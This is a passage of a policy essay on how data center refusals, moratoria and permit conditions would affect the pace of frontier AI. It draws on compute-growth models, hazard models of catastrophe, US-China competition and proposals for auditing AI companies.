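But this assumes that algorithmic progress doesn't depend on chips. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute, and Whitfill and colleagues include this in their model. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. The horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. The algorithms improve at a rate that depends on experimental compute and on how much harder new ideas are to find. Over time, the growth of algorithms settles at a fixed multiple of the growth of experimental compute, so both sources of progress become proportional to the growth of compute. If compute growth halves, so does the growth of the horizon. On this view,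 a freeze would also slow algorithmic progress, and a year without new chips would eventually delay AI capabilities by close to a year.

The evidence for the model is decent but limited. One of its predictions is that, among AI models built with the same algorithms, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The researchers tested this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, and a single shared slope explained about 91 percent of the variation within them, though the line flattens somewhat at the high end. When they added human researchers to the model as a second input, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50.

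Two assumptions limit how well the result applies to a freeze. First, the result describes growth only after it has settled at a new rate, but in the first months of a freeze researchers would still have plenty of untried ideas to test on existing chips. Second, it assumes there will be no software-only singularity, in which AI systems do research so well that algorithms improve rapidly without more hardware. That assumption is contested and may become harder to defend. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, had recently been doubling about every month, though those agents also run on chips.

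So the critics' estimate is fairly accurate for a national freeze. Losing three-quarters of a year's new capacity sets the world's total capacity back by eight months. That delays capability by a little over four months if algorithms keep improving at the same rate despite the freeze, or by nearly eight if their progress depends fully on compute.

A lasting slowdown in the growth of computing power delays AI progress much more than a single lost year does, and the delay is longer for more advanced milestones. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its computing budget, in which growth slows after about 2028, and found that an agent that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. These dates rest on data up to 2025 and may well be wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise includes limits on infrastructure and energy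 in a scenario where AI systems in 2030 are still only useful assistants. But in that scenario existing training methods also fall short, which local refusals can't cause.

### Chips that already exist

The lag formula describes the world's total capacity, and the leading AI companies use less than half of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. Much of the rest is used for recommending advertisements and videos, running free models or serving smaller firms. In a shortage, the companies with the fastest-growing revenue can outbid these other users. Anthropic has already added capacity without waiting for a new building by renting all of Colossus 1 from xAI, which gave it the equivalent of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

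OpenAI's figures illustrate how much lost time reallocating computing power could recover. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, so a doubling equals six months of its usual growth. If OpenAI doubled its share of the world's chips during a one-year freeze, it would end the year six months behind schedule instead of twelve. It also used about half its computing in 2025 to serve customers. Moving half of that to research would raise its research computing by 50 percent, which equals another three and a half months of growth. Doing both would leave OpenAI about two and a half months behind.

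That would be an expensive choice, because the customers pay for the chips. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a lab divides its chips among customers, capability research and safety research, so a larger share for capability research has to come out of one of the others. A lab that was short of chips and afraid of its rivals might take them from safety research, in which case a refusal could make AI more dangerous.

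A shortage of computing could instead lead a company to cut research so that it can serve waiting customers. OpenAI gave research a smaller share of its computing in 2025 than in 2024, and according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), demand for AI output now appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. No shortage caused by refusals has occurred, so there is no good evidence on how companies would respond to one.

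Frontier AI companies can't keep outbidding other users for computing forever. In one of Epoch AI's illustrations, two companies with a fifth of the world's computing increase it a third faster each year than everyone else. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. By then they would have few other users left to outbid, so any shortage of buildings would directly constrain frontier AI. The same refusal would therefore constrain it more around 2030 than it does now.

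Companies can also put better chips into old buildings. OpenAI's electrical capacity tripled in 2025 while its computing power quadrupled, so it got about a third more computing power from each megawatt. The moratorium bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez seems meant to address this. According to the newsletter Debate Arguments, it would stop companies from upgrading covered data centers as well as from building them. The Washington Examiner's *We've seen the data center hysterics before*, an opinion piece against the bill, puts the threshold for new construction at 20 MW. A county pause on new applications, by contrast, would usually still let companies install new chips in existing buildings.

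### What the extra time is worth

The value of a few added weeks or months depends on what safety researchers can do with them. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. At each moment there is some chance per month of an irreversible loss of human control:

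hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*)

State hazard comes from the models already in use and builds up for as long as they stay in use. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model, because nobody can be sure how it will behave. Total step hazard depends on how far capability advances, so going slower doesn't reduce it. The stock of safety knowledge, *S*, lowers the hazard from every later model, and adding about 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard.

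In this scenario, the period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) uses the same numbers and reports that a year of ordinary safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. That figure allows a rough estimate of how much the lags above would reduce the risk. If a refusal moved the whole period back by 51 days and safety researchers kept working at their usual rate, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 70 percent. A 12-day lag would lower it to about 74 percent.

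These figures should not be read as predictions, because the 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts about AI, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research. But the conversion does show that even a 51-day delay would be worth a great deal if the danger is that large and safety research is that productive.

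If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down raises the risk of catastrophe because the world spends more months with each dangerous model. In Gan's example, a rule limits capability research to a small share of a lab's computing, which stretches the 18 months to 30. If safety research is useless, that rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A chip shortage would slow research in much the same way.

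The timing of the delay matters too. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that extra time is most valuable late in this period, when the danger is greatest and the available models can help most with safety work. But the construction schedule determines when refusing a data center gains time, whatever stage AI has reached by then. Gan's results only partly support this objection. A year-long pause works best at the start if safety research is equally productive throughout. It works better about nine months in if stronger models triple the productivity of that research and half of the early knowledge becomes outdated.

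### What happens when construction resumes

Some opponents of a pause fear an overhang, in which progress held back during the pause arrives all at once afterward. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites a warning from the AI Futures Project that chips left unused under an international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement ended. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, lists a sudden jump in capability as one of three ways a pause would raise the risk.

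The worry about rapid catch-up applies more to a pause on training than to a refusal to build. Companies keep installing chips during a training pause, so they resume with far more than they had when they stopped. Gan models a pause in which safety research makes no progress. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard while the lab waits, then subtracts 0.201 because the lab passes more quickly through the dangerous later stages. The chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, so the fast catch-up helps in this model. But a pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk. The favorable result also assumes that doubling the speed of progress only doubles the monthly danger from training stronger models. If the danger rose faster than that, a rapid catch-up could be harmful, as the critics say.

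A halt on construction would not leave such a stockpile of working chips, but researchers might develop better algorithms that they couldn't yet run at full scale, and manufacturers might keep making chips and store them, possibly in large quantities. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, more than OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Manufacturers would more likely sell the chips abroad than store them, but either way the delay would be partly temporary.

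Even if companies had stockpiled chips, they would need a year or more to put up the buildings and connect the power, so capability wouldn't jump on the day a halt ended. Local refusals are even less likely to cause a jump, because hundreds of pauses expire on different dates. The overhang argument applies mainly to a national halt with a single end date, especially one that let developers prepare sites and order equipment while they waited.

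### Who catches up

A refusal in the United States doesn't bind a laboratory in China. Gan reports that AI Futures puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. A 51-day lag would use up between a fifth and two-fifths of that lead if the rival kept its pace.

If the leader slowed down, the rival probably would too, because the rival learns from the leader. In the scenario modeled in Gan's paper on agreements, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from copying the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as it closes the gap, so it takes 12 months to catch up. With as much computing as the leader, it would take only 4.4 months. AI Futures Project also argues that slower American progress would give Chinese companies weaker models to imitate and worse algorithms to steal. Gan fitted the model to that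 group's estimates, however, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

Measurements of computing capacity suggest that China is far behind the United States. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI, although comparing two sites doesn't establish the gap between two countries. Anthropic describes democratic countries' lead in computing as substantial and calls computing the most important ingredient of frontier models. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and has an interest in the argument, but refusals on the present scale seem unlikely to erase a gap of that size.

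Free models that anyone can download are a closer competitor. In June they were about four months behind the best closed models, and in October they were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, by Epoch AI's measure. A national freeze that delayed the leading developers by four to eight months could erase most of that lead. Defenders would then have less of an advantage from access to stronger models when the free ones arrived, even though the free ones wouldn't arrive any sooner.

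Delay also changes the ranking of American AI companies, because a general shortage of data centers helps whichever company has the most computing in reserve. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and its AI laboratory probably used less than half of that, so it could move chips to frontier work more easily than a rival that rents everything. Zoning boards can't take into account which company is the most careful, so delay may not favor that company.

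Gan also finds that some domestic rules lower the danger for the leader but can raise it worldwide. This happens when the rules slow the leader near the end of the period and let a racing follower catch up at a high capability. Rules that spread the delay over the whole period do better. Refusals probably spread the delay too, since a missing data center slows work at every stage, but nobody has modeled them this way.

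### Time for writing rules

Supporters of refusals can accept most of this and still argue that a short delay is useful if somebody is writing rules in the meantime. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, criticizes the habit of treating a temporary delay as worthless. She argues that many valuable technologies have developed slowly because regulators or scientists were cautious, including vaccines against strep A, which American regulators kept out of human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s. That case shows that long delays are possible, but also that they can lead to deaths, since strep A was killing 500,000 people a year.

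How much a delay helps depends on which rules people need time to write. The AI Now Institute wants a time-limited national moratorium so that local governments, states and utility commissions can regulate the construction of data centers. A year is a reasonable time to write a zoning code or an electricity tariff, and many places have taken less.

Rules about the models themselves would take longer. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), in comments on a proposed federal framework, writes that the framework's most important requirements rely on things that don't yet exist, including methods for evaluating severe risks, measures of loss of control, and a body of certified assessors to carry out audits. It expects these to take several years to build. A lag of 12 or 51 days makes little difference on that timescale, but the four to eight months from a national freeze might cover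 a useful part of it.

AI Futures Project is more optimistic about simple rules. It thinks the government could order companies today, with little preparation, to stop improving frontier models, and add better measures later. If that is right, a lack of political will is a bigger obstacle than a lack of time, and refusals would be useful because they put pressure on Congress. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies have also added some pressure by signing an open letter that asks the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI.

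### Safety conditions in a permit

A county or state could approve a data center on the condition that its operator submits to audits or tests its models before using them there. Unlike a refusal, this would give the company a way to earn approval by being safer, at least in principle.

No American permit appears to have set conditions on a data center's AI models. The conditions on record concern water, noise, power, traffic and money, and even the Texas audit did not cover the models.

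One reason is that courts generally expect a condition on a land-use permit to address the effects of the land use. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a state agency let a couple build a larger beach house only if they allowed the public to walk across their property. The Supreme Court struck down the condition because it had no real connection to the harm that the agency said the house would cause. That case was about taking a property right, so it wouldn't directly decide a dispute over an audit. But a developer's lawyers would still ask how a model's behavior relates to the use of the land, and a county would have trouble answering. A state acting under its own AI law would have a stronger argument, unless Congress had displaced that law.

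The permit may also bind the wrong company. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware from cloud providers, so a condition on the landowner would have to pass through one lease, perhaps two, to reach the company that trains the model. The condition would also cover only one site, so a company could skip testing, train its model at a site without conditions, and then copy the finished model to any number of other sites.

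Then somebody would have to check. The options in AI Futures Project's proposal show how much access that takes:

- Companies spend at least 70 percent of their computing on outside customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish. Auditors with the access of a trusted employee confirm how the company uses its chips.
- Companies may use AI for their own research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors examine what the models are doing and decide whether it counts as AI research.
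- Several independent assessors estimate the danger each company creates, and the government caps it, for example at a 1 percent chance per month of existential catastrophe.

A county zoning administrator can measure noise at the property line but can't do any of this. A state might hire auditors if enough qualified ones existed. A federal agency would be in the best position, since it could cover every site a company uses and coordinate with other governments.

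Even supporters of strict controls tend to prefer controls triggered by what AI models can do, rather than by data center construction. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes setting thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to create severe risks. Once a company crosses one, the government would give it incentives to shift resources to serving customers or making further research safer. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* supports the same approach and cites broad data center bans as an example of the poorly reasoned policy a public backlash could produce. The thresholds would affect only companies whose models cross them, whereas a moratorium applies equally to data centers for weather forecasting and for automated AI research.

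A more modest condition might suit local and state permits better. An official can count the chips in a building, meter its electricity and require the owner to name the tenants, all of which have some connection to the load on the grid. These measures would create records that a later national or international agreement would need, though they would not make a model safe. In the AI Futures Project's plan for a pause agreed between the United States and China, as Gan describes it, each side declares its computing, and inspectors count chips and audit data centers. That would be easier at sites designed for inspection.

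### Sites that train models and sites that run them

Refusing a training site is a more direct way to try to delay dangerous models, though training sites are also the easiest to move. Epoch AI notes that more capacity at a single site makes it easier to train more capable models, so losing the largest planned campus could hold back the largest planned training run. The effect on research as a whole would be weaker, because most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments instead of final training runs, and a company can spread experiments over many smaller sites.

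Refusing a data center meant for running models mostly affects the people who use AI. In *Is a compute crunch coming*, Epoch AI expects that a shortage of this capacity would raise the price of the best models and push everyday users to smaller, cheaper ones. It also expects efficiency to improve fast enough that those smaller models soon match today's frontier. The capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing grew 2.6-fold. If a refusal removed a fifth of the year's new chips and the efficiency gains continued, it would delay growth in agent capacity by about 31 days, compared with 50 days for raw computing.

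Refusing deployment sites might leave fewer chances for misuse and slow the replacement of workers, because fewer copies of a model would be running. But it is an odd way to prevent a loss of control. The AI Futures Project's simplest proposal would make companies spend all their computing on customers, because chips that serve customers aren't training the next model. A town that refuses a deployment site reduces the capacity for serving customers, which the proposal would increase. The refusal also slows training by reducing the revenue that pays for it, and this effect may matter more over several years.

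The distinction is also less firm than it sounds, because a site that runs models for customers during the day can run them as automated researchers at night, or have them generate data for training a successor. The AI Futures Project proposal would therefore forbid companies from training on customer data or buying AI-generated data from outside. Enforcing an "inference only" permit would require inspections inside the building long after the zoning hearing.
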